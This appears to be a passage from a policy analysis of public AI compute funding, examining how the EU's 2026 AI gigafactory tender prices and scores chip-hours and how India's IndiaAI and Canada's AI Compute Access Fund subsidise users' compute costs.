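When EuroHPC chooses a host, it considers the total cost of ownership along with experience, site quality and service to users. This competition puts some pressure on costs, but it also gives applicants a reason to estimate low. If an estimate turns out too low, taxpayers pay for the overrun, and the regulation leaves the EU's share of it to the agreements with the host.

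Taxpayers also pay for idle chips. If users take only half of the hours in the example, the cost per used hour is €2.74 instead of €1.37, but the host's funding doesn't change. The host would recover its costs even with no users. Because funding doesn't depend on use, EuroHPC avoids the cycle of rising rates at US university centres. It deals with idle time mainly through its governing board, which monitors who uses the EU's time and can move hours from one group of users to another.

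As the buyer, the public side also takes on the risk that a supplier fails. According to its 2024 accounts, EuroHPC could lose up to €88.4 million in advances to one supplier in financial difficulty, slightly more than the purchase price of the machine in the example. A government that pays for hours after using them avoids this risk, but the machine's owner bears it and will want a higher price in return.

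In return, the funder can see the real cost. EuroHPC could compare audited running costs from several hosts to see which sites are expensive to run, and use them to judge later applications. Reports that arrive years late are less useful for this because chips and electricity prices will have changed.

The regulation's main argument for EuroHPC is that countries acting alone would duplicate each other's machines and lack the scale for the largest ones. It also says that public money should address market failures without crowding out private investment, which is why most large companies have to pay. These are good arguments for buying machines together but weaker ones for refunding costs, since countries could also pool their money to buy hours from a private operator. A better argument for sharing costs is that each country's contribution buys it a known share of the computing time, so a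 government can justify the spending at home without agreeing on a price with the others.

Public ownership also gives the EU more control over the machines. Davies and Vipra consider this kind of provision useful for sensitive uses and for supporting science, but they warn that it can spread money too thinly across types of computing, and that large projects make it hard to coordinate partners and specify hardware. Paying commercial providers for computing time instead carries the risk that the subsidy mostly benefits the companies that already dominate the market.

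The EU has already moved partway towards that alternative. The 2026 amendment lets it promise to buy computing time on AI gigafactories instead of paying part of their construction cost. A gigafactory needs at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI Factories.

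## EU AI gigafactories, paid per chip-hour under a cost cap

Regulation 2026/150, adopted by the Council of the EU, limits the EU's support for an AI gigafactory to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, whether the EU contributes to that cost or promises to buy computing time of the same value. The participating countries must contribute at least as much as the EU. The consortium that builds the centre pays for everything else, including all running costs, whereas the EU shares those costs for most EuroHPC supercomputers.

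EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), dated 28 July and published on 30 July, provide only for the EU to buy computing time. Bidders quote a price per chip-hour, and the 17% remains as a cap on how much the EU buys.

### What the tender covers

The tender has two lots, for medium and large centres, and each lot has two phases.

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
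| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project in phase 1 | €100m | €200m |
| EU money per project in phase 2 | Up to €400m | Up to €800m |

The sizes are in H100-equivalents, which express any AI chip as a multiple of one NVIDIA H100. JUPITER, the most powerful of the existing AI Factories, has about 24,000.

Only the €1 billion for phase 1 is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which governments are still negotiating. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the Commission expects up to €10 billion of EU and national money to bring in at least €20 billion of private investment.

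EuroHPC sorts the services into three layers. Layer 1 is direct access to the machines for experts who bring their own software. Layer 2 adds a managed platform with the usual tools for building AI models already installed. Layer 3 offers finished services, such as a hosted model that a town hall can query or tools for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act. Layer 1 is not priced separately, so the public buyer pays as much for a laboratory that wants only bare machines as for one that uses the whole platform.

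The first contract splits the purchased time between Layer 2 and Layer 3, 50/50 in Lot 1 and 60/40 in Lot 2.

A chip-hour is an odd unit for Layer 3 because the town hall cares about how many questions the model answers, which depends on how efficiently the provider's software uses the chips. If one provider needs twice as many chip-hours per answer as another, the same budget buys half as many answers at the same price per chip-hour. A service-level agreement could address this by setting minimum speeds, and EuroHPC gives points for service quality, but the price comparison doesn't account for differences in efficiency.

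### Why EuroHPC chose to buy time

In answers to questions before the tender, EuroHPC JU said it planned to let each bidder choose between the two forms of support and to treat both forms equally in the evaluation. It would have paid a capital contribution up front and spread the purchase over about five years.

| | Capital contribution | Guaranteed purchase |
|---|---|---|
| When the EU pays | Up front | Over five years from opening |
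| What the EU gets | Part of the machine, and time on it | Time only |
| Value left in the chips after the contract | Returns to the EU as extra time if the consortium takes over the EU's part | Stays with the consortium |

EuroHPC justifies the purchase by arguing that gigafactories, which cost at least €4–5 billion each, should be mainly commercial projects. It says the public side should act as a "strategic anchor customer", an early and reliable buyer that makes lenders and investors more willing to take part. This reasoning supports public support of some kind, but it would justify a capital contribution nearly as well as a purchase.

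Two other advantages probably mattered. EuroHPC pays only for a centre that works, so it avoids the kind of exposure it has to one supercomputer supplier in financial difficulty. It can also rank all bids by a single price, without converting capital contributions into an equivalent price.

The drawback is that the consortium has to finance the whole centre, usually at a higher interest rate than a government pays. If it borrows €100 million over five years at 8%, it repays €25.0 million a year, while a government borrowing the same amount at 3% would repay €21.8 million. The consortium has to recover the difference, €16 million over five years, from its customers.

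Before the tender, EuroHPC had promised to allow for this by making the purchase financially equivalent to the capital contribution. At an 8% discount rate, a €100 million contribution is worth five yearly payments of €25 million, or €125 million in total. The tender instead seems to cap total payments at €100 million. Five payments of €20 million are worth only about €80 million on opening day, so the switch to a purchase also made the support less generous.

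### Construction, demand and price risk

The consortium has up to 18 months after signing to open the centre. EuroHPC then audits it, and payments start only once the centre passes. If the owner has already bought €588 million of equipment with financing that costs 8% a year, each month of delay costs it about €3.9 million.

The consortium also bears most of the demand risk. A Lot 1 centre of the minimum size would need about 7,270 of NVIDIA's GB200, a newer chip that counts as 3.44 H100s. Those chips could supply 63.7 million chip-hours a year. The EU and the national government together spend €40 million a year, which would buy 13.3 million chip-hours, or 21% of the capacity, at an average price of €3.00 per chip-hour.

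If the centre costs €150 million a year, which is within the range Epoch AI's figures imply for the 15–30 megawatts EuroHPC expects at this size, the consortium has to earn the other €110 million from private customers. At the same price, it breaks even if they take 73% of the remaining hours and loses about €35 million a year if they take only half.

EuroHPC pays for services that are "procured and available", so taxpayers probably still pay €3.00 for a chip-hour that no researcher books. The EU's hours should be easier to fill than to sell, because they are free for largely the same users who get free time on EuroHPC's supercomputers.

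The public could also overpay if market prices fall. Bidders quote one price for each chip and service layer for the whole contract, but the rent for a given chip tends to fall as newer ones arrive. If the rent starts at €3.00 per chip-hour and falls by 20% a year, it is €1.23 in the fifth year and averages €2.02 over the five years. A bid at today's market price of €3.00 could look reasonable, but the public would pay about 50% more than a customer who renegotiated every year. EuroHPC expects deep discounts for such a large advance commitment, but it has no rule for comparing bids with future prices.

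In phase 2, a bidder needs a binding plan to reach the full 75,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents and has at most 12 months to do so once money is available, but the EU doesn't promise that the money will come. This is a mild version of the problem in the first section, where a firm hesitates to build because the payer might change its mind afterwards. Phase 1 solves this problem for about a fifth of a small centre's capacity, but phase 2 does not solve it.

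### From chip prices to H100-equivalent prices

Bidders may use different chips, so EuroHPC divides each price by the chip's score:

normalised price = price per chip-hour ÷ chip's score

The H100 has a score of 1.00 and the GB200 has a score of 3.44. Suppose a Lot 1 bidder offers the GB200 for €2.50 per chip-hour in Layer 2 and €3.50 in Layer 3. Dividing these prices by 3.44 gives €0.73 and €1.02 per H100-equivalent hour. The two layers count equally in Lot 1, so the bid's price is about €0.87. In Lot 2, where the cheaper layer counts for 60%, the same offer would come to about €0.84.

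The next table shows the average price per chip-hour that would be equally competitive for other chips.

| Chip | Score | Price per chip-hour that equals €0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 1.00 | €0.87 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.32 | €2.02 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 3.02 | €2.63 |
| Google TPU v7 | 3.34 | €2.91 |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 3.44 | €3.00 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 4.55 | €3.97 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin | 7.26 | €6.33 |

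If a bidder offers several kinds of chip, EuroHPC adds up their hourly prices and divides the total by the sum of their scores.

The tender's worked examples use a different scale, with scores of 100, 125 and 200. In the first, a chip that scores 125 at the same €2.50 and €3.50 has a price of 0.024. If 100 stands for one H100, that means €2.40 per H100-equivalent hour. The scale doesn't affect the ranking, because EuroHPC only compares each bid with the cheapest one, but a bidder who mixed the two scales would be wrong by a factor of 100. The second example drops decimals partway through the calculation and gets a price score of 89.55 instead of 89.26, a difference that could matter only in a very close contest.

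### What the chip score rewards

EuroHPC calculates the scores from specifications, without running anything on the chips. AI chips can work with numbers of 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Fewer bits make the arithmetic faster and less precise. For each number format, the formula in Annex 6 of the tender is

P = 1 ÷ (1/M + 1/C), where M = I × BW ÷ f

C is how many calculations the chip can do per second, and BW is how many bytes it can read from its memory per second. I is a fixed number of calculations per byte, from 0.125 for 32-bit numbers to 1 for 4-bit ones. The last term, f, is fixed at 0.001. Annex 6 describes f as the share of memory speed that is useful in practice, but the formula divides by f, which in effect assumes that a chip reuses each byte about a thousand times.

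According to NVIDIA, the H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations a second and move 3.35 trillion bytes a second to or from memory. M is therefore 0.5 × 3.35 ÷ 0.001 = 1,675, and P is 907. If the chip calculated twice as fast with the same memory, P would rise by only 30%. The formula favours chips whose memory can supply data as fast as they can process it, which makes sense because extra calculating speed is wasted while a chip waits for data.

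EuroHPC then takes a weighted sum over the number formats and divides it by the H100's total, which it sets at 501.08. The table applies the formula to NVIDIA's published figures for both chips.

| Number format | Weight | P for the H100 | P for the GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5% | 58 | 74 |
| 16-bit | 35% | 454 | 1,111 |
| 8-bit | 37.5% | 907 | 2,222 |
| 4-bit, floating-point | 11.25% | 0 | 4,444 |
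| 4-bit, integer | 11.25% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 502 | 1,726 |

The GB200's sum is 3.44 times the official H100 figure, which exactly matches its listed score. About 1.0 of that 3.44 comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 doesn't support and which is more useful for running finished models cheaply than for training them. A research group that works in 16-bit numbers gets about 2.45 H100-hours from each GB200-hour, so at an average of €3.00 per GB200-hour it pays €1.22 per H100-equivalent hour instead of €0.87.

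Annex 6 requires bidders with unlisted chips to report sustained rather than peak speeds, but NVIDIA's headline figures, which are peak speeds, reproduce the H100 baseline almost exactly. A new chip will therefore look slightly worse than it should if its maker follows the instruction.

At least one gap in the listed scores seems too large to reflect what users would notice. The GB300 scores 4.55, 51% more than the B300's 3.02, although both use the same generation of NVIDIA chip. The GB300 is sold as part of a complete rack. The formula's only chip-specific inputs are reported specifications, so the difference has to come from those. At the same price per chip-hour, a bidder offering the GB300 looks a third cheaper per point of score.

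The specification score leaves out memory size, electricity use and the links between chips. Bidders must report results on real training and inference tasks, but these count for 15 of the 100 technical points, or 3 of the 100 points in the final ranking. The specification score affects both the price (25 points) and the count of chips (12.5 points). A bidder therefore gains from anything that raises the score without changing the service, as a hospital can by recording a more serious diagnosis. However, EuroHPC publishes the scores in advance, checks the calculations for unlisted chips, and requires bidders to accept the method.

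### How much the price counts

A bid must first reach 60 points out of 100 for technical quality, impact and financial soundness, along with minimum scores on each part. The final ranking is then

final score = 0.5 × quality + 0.25 × scale and service + 0.25 × price

The cheapest bid gets 100 points for price, and every other bid gets 100 × (cheapest price ÷ its own price). If the cheapest bid is €0.75, a bid of €0.87 gets 86 points. The 14 points it loses on price lower its final score by only 3.5, which it can make up with 7 extra points for quality.

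Size can also outweigh price. In phase 1 of Lot 1, a centre with 25,000 H100-equivalents gets 5 points for scale, and one with 50,000 gets 25 points. The 20 extra points are worth 5 in the final ranking. Suppose one bidder offers 25,000 at €0.87 per H100-equivalent hour, and another offers 50,000 at €1.05, with all else equal. The second bidder loses 4.2 points on price but gains 5 on size, so it wins. At its price, the phase 1 money buys about 190 million H100-equivalent hours, compared with 229 million from the first bidder.

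This may be deliberate, since the EU wants large centres in Europe as well as cheap computing time. But it rewards bidders for planning capacity even though they would have to pay for its idle hours themselves. Optimistic bidders are the most likely to plan such capacity.

The public budget is fixed, so a lower price gets EuroHPC more hours for the same money, unless there are no more hours to buy. A bidder that cuts its price therefore owes more hours. As with donated time, those hours cost the bidder little if it expects its chips to be idle, but each one costs it a sale if it expects a queue of customers. So the cheapest bids could come from the consortia that are least sure of finding other customers, which is one reason for EuroHPC to have accountants examine the business plans.

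### The 17% cap

In phase 1, the EU pays either the fixed sum for the lot or 17% of the centre's IT capital cost, whichever is lower. The 17% is lower if that cost is below about €588 million in Lot 1 or €1,176 million in Lot 2.

Both thresholds are within reach. Epoch AI's estimate works out at $38 million per megawatt, including buildings, so a Lot 1 centre of 15–30 megawatts would cost $0.6–1.1 billion and a Lot 2 centre of 20–50 megawatts $0.8–1.9 billion. Buildings don't count towards the cap, so the 17% will probably be the limit for some smaller bids.

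It may well be the limit for the largest projects too. To get the full €1 billion over both phases, a Lot 2 project would need nearly €5.9 billion of IT equipment. By Epoch AI's figure, a whole centre at the minimum final size of 150 megawatts costs about $5.7 billion.

Annex 4 of the tender defines the cost that counts.

| Counts towards the cap | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| AI chips, other processors, memory and storage | The building and preparation of the site |
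| Networks, including the one-off cost of a fibre link to an internet exchange | General utilities |
| Racks, dedicated cooling and power equipment for the racks | Electricity, staff and other operating costs |
| System software, licences and the cloud software that serves customers | Value-added tax |

The boundary is clear for chips but vague for a cooling plant, which might be "dedicated" to the computers or part of the building. It is also vague for software written by the consortium's own staff, because their wages could be an investment or an operating cost. Annex 4 states that its list is incomplete, but the main text excludes any cost that the definition doesn't explicitly mention, so a bidder can find support for either treatment of a borderline cost.

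A consortium can raise its cap by relabeling building costs as IT, but it must then deliver more computing time. Suppose a Lot 1 consortium has €500 million of IT costs and moves €40 million of general cooling and electrical work into that category. The cap rises by €6.8 million. If the national government matches this, the public side buys €13.6 million more computing time. At €3.00 per chip-hour, the consortium has to deliver 4.5 million more chip-hours. The table assumes that running a chip for an extra hour costs €0.30.

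| What the chips would do otherwise | Consortium's gain from relabelling |
|---|---|
| Sit idle | €12.2m |
| Serve private customers at €3.00 | None |
| Serve private customers at €3.50 | −€2.3m |

The incentive is therefore weaker than under cost reimbursement, where relabelling a cost brings in money without extra work. It mainly affects a consortium short of customers, and it disappears once IT costs reach €588 million.

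A consortium can also raise its IT costs without relabelling anything by buying equipment from one of its members at an inflated price. If that member charges €550 million for machines worth €500 million, the cap rises by €8.5 million and the extra €50 million stays within the consortium, though any outside investors would object. The regulation allows technology suppliers to join a consortium but requires stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest when they do.

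Inflating its costs hurts a bidder in the competition. Bidders have to show how they derived their hourly prices from their costs, so an extra €50 million in costs should either raise the price or leave a gap that the financial experts can see.

### Updating prices for phase 2

Nobody can sensibly quote a price today for chips that don't exist yet. EuroHPC will instead take each winner's phase 1 price per H100-equivalent hour for each layer and update it with a formula:

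new price = 0.8 × old price × inflation ratio × compute price ratio + 0.2 × old price

The inflation ratio is the change in an index that gives equal weight to producer prices for computers and electronics and producer prices for energy. The compute price ratio is the change in the public on-demand rental prices of three equally weighted chips (the GB200, the MI355X and Google's TPU v7), adjusted for performance.

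Suppose the old price is €0.87, the inflation index has risen by 6%, and compute rents have fallen by 30%. The formula multiplies the old price by 0.8 × 1.06 × 0.70 + 0.2 = 0.794, which gives €0.69, or about €5.02 per chip-hour for a Vera Rubin chip with a score of 7.26. The public price falls by 21%, compared with 30% for compute rents. The last term in the formula always keeps a fifth of the old price, which gives the consortium some protection but reduces the public's savings when prices fall quickly.

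The formula also counts inflation twice, because rents already reflect what sellers pay for equipment and power. If both indexes rise by 6% for the same reason, the formula raises the price by 9.9%. The tender states elsewhere that the price per unit of performance will be no higher in phase 2 than in phase 1. If that promise works as a ceiling, the double counting matters only when rents are falling, when it makes the public price fall too slowly.

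On-demand rents are a questionable guide to what large customers pay. At Amazon, they can be two or three times the reserved price. If sellers cut their negotiated prices but not their public ones, the index won't reflect the cut. A third of the index tracks the rent for Google's own chip, and Google is the chip's main seller. A 30% rise in that rent would raise the phase 2 price by 8%. Google is unlikely to change its prices to influence the phase 2 price, but an index that covers so few sellers can move for reasons that have little to do with a gigafactory's costs.

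The update discourages unrealistically low first bids because the phase 1 price carries over into phase 2, which could be worth four times as much. A consortium that bids below cost to win phase 1 would also have to supply chip-hours at a loss in phase 2.

### Cost disclosure and very low bids

The public buyer pays a price, but bidders must still give it detailed cost figures. Each bid must include the centre's total cost over five years, split into capital and operating costs, and an estimate of the consortium's cost of capital. Bidders must also test how the total changes if energy prices move by 20%, hardware arrives late or customers use fewer hours. A panel of three to six financial experts then examines the figures.

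The quotes are forecasts, and bidders write them to win. Hosts of EuroHPC supercomputers must submit audited operating costs every year, but for gigafactories the regulation requires only a yearly audit report and data on how the EU's computing time is used. EuroHPC may therefore never learn whether a centre that quoted €0.87 per chip-hour actually cost €0.60 or €1.20 to run. The actual cost would be useful to know before the next tender and easy to ask for. Other governments may not see the quotes, since the EU can keep a winner's unit prices confidential.

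Under EU procurement rules, EuroHPC can reject an abnormally low bid after asking the bidder to explain the price. This rule is harder to apply to chips than to roads. A road bid below the cost of the asphalt is a warning sign, but a price far below full cost can be rational for chips if other customers have already paid for the machines. A bidder could honestly defend €0.40 per H100-equivalent hour this way and still go bankrupt if those customers left.

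A low bidder can also save money by providing lower-quality chip-hours. A team training a large model needs thousands of chips at the same time, and the same number of chip-hours scattered across small gaps in the schedule is almost useless to it. The tender requires consortia to provide large undivided blocks only on a best-efforts basis, so commercial customers who pay more may well get those blocks instead.

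### Criticism and the timetable

In March, before the tender came out, KI Bundesverband (2026), which represents German AI companies, wrote that publicly funded capacity should not go to the large non-European cloud companies whose dominance the programme is meant to counter. It wanted to exclude any consortium that such a company controls and to give European users priority.

The tender requires a European entity to control each consortium's coordinator, and core operations must stay in the EU. But global cloud companies can take part and can be anchor customers. Anchor customers may run their share of the machine as they like, exempt from most of the rules on European control, although the centre must still screen their users. Bidders that start with a few large customers need a dated plan for finding more.

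The payment model makes this compromise hard to avoid. A consortium that has to sell about four-fifths of its capacity needs very large customers soon after opening, and the American cloud companies are the obvious ones. If the EU wanted fewer of them as customers, it would have to buy more chip-hours itself or accept smaller centres.

Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, points out that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion is committed and that the chips are still American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to secure the hardware, and EuroHPC only encourages bidders to add European chips by phase 2. The tender does require plans for a European-controlled software stack within four years of opening.

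National budgets have caused the first delay. Eighteen countries signed the joint purchasing agreement. Even a top-ranked bid can't win without a firm funding commitment from its host country, and a government can limit its support to the best bid on its territory. EuroHPC JU excludes governments from the selection, partly so that their matching money doesn't count as a national decision to favour a company, which would bring in the rules on state aid.

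Bids for both lots were originally due on 12 November 2026. A week earlier, a notice in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 so that all countries could finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments. It kept the Lot 2 deadline at 3 December 2026. Bidders had to resubmit everything through new links, including tenders they had already sent.

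At the launch, EuroHPC JU (2026) planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected the centres to open within 18 months. Early 2027 looks tight for the four Lot 1 projects, because their bids won't arrive until February and both technical and financial experts must then review them. If the contracts are signed in mid-2027, the first chip-hours could come as late as the end of 2028, and the five years of payments would then run until the end of 2033.

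## Compute subsidies for users in India and Canada

India and Canada pay part of the cost of compute that users buy themselves, whereas the EU, in its gigafactory tender, buys chip-hours and gives most of them to researchers and small firms. India first fixes the price per GPU-hour, while Canada accepts whatever price the firm has agreed with its supplier.

### How the lowest bid becomes India's price

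The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹104 billion (about $1.15 billion at ₹90 to the dollar). Compute accounts for ₹45.6 billion of this, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). IndiaAI, the unit of the electronics and IT ministry (MeitY) that runs the programme, relies mainly on private providers for the chips and decides what they may charge.

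MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) describes the first tender, which opened in August 2024. Nineteen companies bid, 13 made presentations, and 10 passed the technical review. Each quoted hourly prices for the chips it could supply, on demand and with commitments of one, six or twelve months. IndiaAI opened the quotes in January 2025. For each type of machine and length of commitment, the lowest quote (called L1) became the price, and other bidders could supply that machine only if they matched it. Approval lasts 36 months, with a possible 12-month extension.

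IndiaAI now takes new suppliers every quarter, but they must match or undercut the existing L1 (lowest-bid) price, according to MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025). New chip types need a new round of bidding. The table compares the first prices with those in IndiaAI's *Price Calculator* in October 2026, in rupees per chip-hour for a single chip.

| Chip | First on-demand price | On demand, October 2026 | 12-month commitment, October 2026 |
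|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (SXM version) | 170 | 153 | 117 |
| NVIDIA H200 (SXM version) | 140 | 140 | 100 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 323 | 291 | 251 |
| AMD MI300X | 210 | 168 | 148 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 64 | 58 | 34 |

Unlike in the gigafactory tender, prices are not adjusted for performance, and some make little sense. One H200 costs ₹140 an hour, a machine with two costs ₹510, and a machine with eight costs ₹1,125. Eight 40 GB A100s cost ₹3,176, while eight 80 GB A100s cost ₹1,087. This happens because each machine size has its own lowest bid, and some sizes probably attracted only one or two bidders. The lowest price for a machine with eight PCIe H100s was ₹9,966 in the first round, and four months later another company bid ₹2,008.

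The matching rule keeps prices low but can limit supply. Suppose three providers have 1,000 chips each and need ₹150, ₹170 and ₹200 an hour to cover their costs. If each bids what it needs, the price is ₹150 and the government gets 1,000 chips. It would have to pay ₹200 to get all 3,000. In the first round, providers offered 18,693 chips, but by March 2025, 14,517 were on offer at L1 prices, 22% fewer. Most of the gap had closed by the end of May, when the government counted 18,417.

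A provider also gains little from bidding lowest, because its rivals can match the bid. Under the rules, the lowest bidder's only guaranteed advantage is that IndiaAI will approve it first. Providers bid low anyway. Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) lists the prices from the second round, in which the provider Cyfuture set the new price for many chips. Its on-demand bids were exactly 10% below the first-round price for five chip types, including the H100, and exactly 20% below it for the MI300X. Cyfuture seems to have discounted the published prices rather than worked up from its own costs, which would be unlikely to produce the same round discount on such different chips.

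### What the price covers and who gets paid

The hourly price covers the machine but not storage, which was ₹1.20 per gigabyte per month in the first round. Data transfer is free because several providers bid zero for it. Providers sell other software services at a discount to their own list prices.

Start-ups, small firms, researchers, students and government bodies can apply to IndiaAI for compute subsidies. IndiaAI automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours and sends larger ones to a committee. Users can submit requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month, and the committee publishes its decisions around the 10th of the following month. Users then have 30 days to start.

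India's government pays up to 40% of compute costs for most users. It pays 100% for companies training foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI*.

A start-up that uses 100,000 H100 hours on demand incurs a bill of ₹15.3 million. IndiaAI pays ₹6.12 million, and the start-up pays the provider the remaining ₹9.18 million on the provider's normal billing cycle. If the start-up can keep the chips busy, reserving 24 of them for six months is cheaper, at about ₹13.0 million for 103,680 hours.

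The provider bears the cost of idle chips. Rediff's *India AI Mission Invites Bids for AI Infrastructure Providers* quotes the original tender, under which IndiaAI pays only for services that people use, up to the approved subsidy, and does not promise to buy anything. In the same tender, IndiaAI asked providers to have 1,000 units available within six months.

### Late chips, idle chips and low bids

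Delivery in India has been slow. Aryan (2025), in *India likely to possess 46K graphics processing units in a fortnight*, reported that officials expected about 46,000 chips by 10 June 2025. Aryan (2026), in *Govt likely to open bids to onboard nearly 12,000-15,000 Nvidia GPUs*, reported that the programme had signed up about 38,000 by December 2025, of which nearly 25,000 were running. The total passed 45,000 around June 2026, about a year late, and probably includes chips that providers had promised but not switched on.

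Accounts differ on how many chips people use. Officials told Aryan that the 25,000 running chips were in use. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), a think tank's critique published a few weeks later, puts the number in use at 15,114 out of about 40,000, with just over 300 users. By either count, at least a third of the chips the government had announced were not being used for the programme.

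The government's other totals don't help much. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gives an official count of 9.3 million approved GPU-hours for 237 projects, enough to run about 1,060 chips for a year. That count must leave out some of the biggest users, because one model developer, Sarvam, received 4,000 chips for six months, or about 17.5 million GPU-hours if they ran constantly.

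Takshashila Institution suspects that slow approvals and strict eligibility checks keep people away. It would prefer vouchers that users could spend on any cloud meeting open standards. A senior official quoted in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) blames weak demand instead: "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." High prices are an unlikely cause, because the official rates are far below list prices. But a start-up still has to pay the other 60% and find people who can use the chips, and the uptake figures would look the same whether the cause was a shortage of money, a shortage of skilled people or slow approvals.

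Some prices also appear to be below full cost. The 12-month H100 price of ₹117 is about $1.30, while the eight-chip server in *Who Pays for Thinking?* costs $1.70 per chip-hour before electricity. Import duties can add 25–30% to the cost of such chips in India, according to Parameter's *Nvidia NVDA B200 pricing cut in India's latest AI compute tender round*. A provider with cheaper equipment might still break even, and one with idle chips gains from any price above the cost of electricity.

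An official told Business Standard that providers can't offer L1 prices to foreign customers because the government subsidises them. The subsidy can't be the whole explanation, because the provider still receives the full L1 price, 40% from the government and 60% from the user. The subsidy lowers the user's price and helps the provider only by bringing in customers.

Nine firms cleared the technical stage of the IndiaAI GPU tender's fourth round, including Yotta, which proposed to supply 17,000 B300 chips. Bidders warned that rising costs and short contracts could make large investments hard to sustain, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*.

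In response, the government plans to encourage providers to sell spare capacity at commercial rates to anyone in the world. In the latest round, for 10,000 chips, it will also commit to buying five years of GPU time, which it will pass on to users as they apply. Even at the earlier rounds' average price of ₹115 an hour, those 438 million hours would cost ₹50 billion, more than the whole compute budget.

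If users used every hour and paid 60%, the government's net cost would be about ₹20 billion. If they used half the hours, it would be about ₹35 billion, because taxpayers would be paying for the idle chips that providers pay for now.

Spending has been low so far. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* showed ₹13.3 billion of subsidy allocated by May 2026, or 29% of the compute budget, but IndiaAI pays out this money only as projects use their hours. By 31 December 2025, three-quarters of the way through the financial year, MeitY had spent 32% of the Mission's 2025–26 funds. The finance ministry then approved half of what MeitY had requested for the following year. MeitY told a parliamentary committee that it had taken "a calibrated implementation approach" to make the best use of the money (Outlook Business, *IndiaAI Mission Misses Fellowship Targets and Faces Budget Cuts, Reveals Parliamentary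 Panel*, 2026).

### Canada's share of the bill

Canada's AI Compute Access Fund has up to C$300 million. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry ministry, uses it to repay part of a firm's cloud bill. The fund does not set prices. The rules are in ISED's *Program Guide* (2025).

ISED repays up to two-thirds of eligible costs for Canadian compute and up to half for foreign compute. Support for foreign compute ends on 31 March 2027, and support for Canadian compute ends a year later. A project's eligible costs must be between C$100,000 and C$5 million, so the most a firm can get is about C$3.3 million. A supplier counts as Canadian if it is registered in Canada and keeps the computers and data there. An American cloud company with a Canadian subsidiary and a data centre in Montreal can therefore qualify for the higher rate.

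| ISED repays a share | The firm pays in full |
|---|---|
| Core compute | Support or service plans |
| Storage | Data transfer fees |
| Licences specific to compute | Legal fees |
| AI and machine-learning processing | Interest, late fees, fines and penalties |
| Operational monitoring | Federal and provincial goods and services taxes |
| Security specific to compute | Prepayment for services after the agreement ends |

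A firm also can't claim a subsidy for compute that it or its subsidiary supplies, which rules out the inflated internal sales that a gigafactory consortium could attempt.

The list gives firms a reason to prefer suppliers that include all their charges in the hourly price. Suppose one Canadian supplier charges $200,000 for compute and $20,000 for data transfer, and another charges $230,000 with free transfer. After the subsidy, the firm pays $86,667 with the first supplier and $76,667 with the second, so it chooses the second, although its full price is $10,000 higher.

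The higher subsidy share for Canadian compute has a larger effect, because a firm that pays a third of a Canadian bill and half of a foreign one will accept a Canadian price up to 50% higher. On a job that costs $200,000 abroad, a Canadian supplier could charge $300,000. The firm would pay $100,000 either way, but the government would pay $200,000 instead of $100,000. From April 2027, when foreign compute gets no subsidy, the Canadian price could reach three times the foreign one before the firm would save money by buying abroad. Competition between Canadian suppliers should keep the actual price well below that.

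The firm pays its supplier first and then claims the money back, normally once a quarter. ISED aims to review each claim within 30 business days. A young company therefore has to cover the government's share for a few months, whereas an Indian user never pays it.

Few nonprofit evaluators would qualify for the fund, because applicants must normally be for-profit companies with fewer than 500 employees and either revenue or a substantial round of outside investment. The fund is for firms that develop, train or operate their own AI models, so a commercial evaluator would have to argue that testing other companies' models fits. India's rules are broader, and an evaluation team at an Indian university could apply.

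Canada has been slow too. The only listed call closed on 31 July 2025, and ISED aimed to decide within 60 to 90 business days, or by December at the latest. It awarded C$66 million to 44 projects on 12 May 2026, according to Refdesk's *Ottawa Awards $66M to 44 AI Companies*. That is 22% of the fund. While applicants waited, ISED explained that the call had attracted a high degree of interest. The delay matters because firms can normally claim only costs they incur after signing an agreement. A firm that signed in June 2026 had ten months left to claim for foreign compute. In July 2026, ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund* page still listed the fund as closed to new applicants.

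### The same job when prices fall by 30%

Suppose a company needs 100,000 chip-hours at $2.00 each. In Canada, it uses a Canadian supplier, and its bill of about C$280,000 is well within the limits. Then the market price falls to $1.40.

| | Government pays | User pays | Supplier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| India at $2.00 | $80,000 | $120,000 | $200,000 |
| India after the fall, no lower bid | $80,000 | $120,000 | $200,000 |
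| India after the fall, new bid at $1.40 | $56,000 | $84,000 | $140,000 |
| Canada at $2.00 | $133,000 | $67,000 | $200,000 |
| Canada after the fall, same contract | $133,000 | $67,000 | $200,000 |
| Canada after the fall, new contract at $1.40 | $93,000 | $47,000 | $140,000 |

In India, the official price stays at $2.00 until a provider bids less. The user pays $1.20 of it, which is less than the unsubsidized market price of $1.40, so the user stays. Users would leave only if the market price fell more than 40% below the official price. Until then, the existing providers keep the $60,000, and none of them has much reason to cut its price because the others can match the cut.

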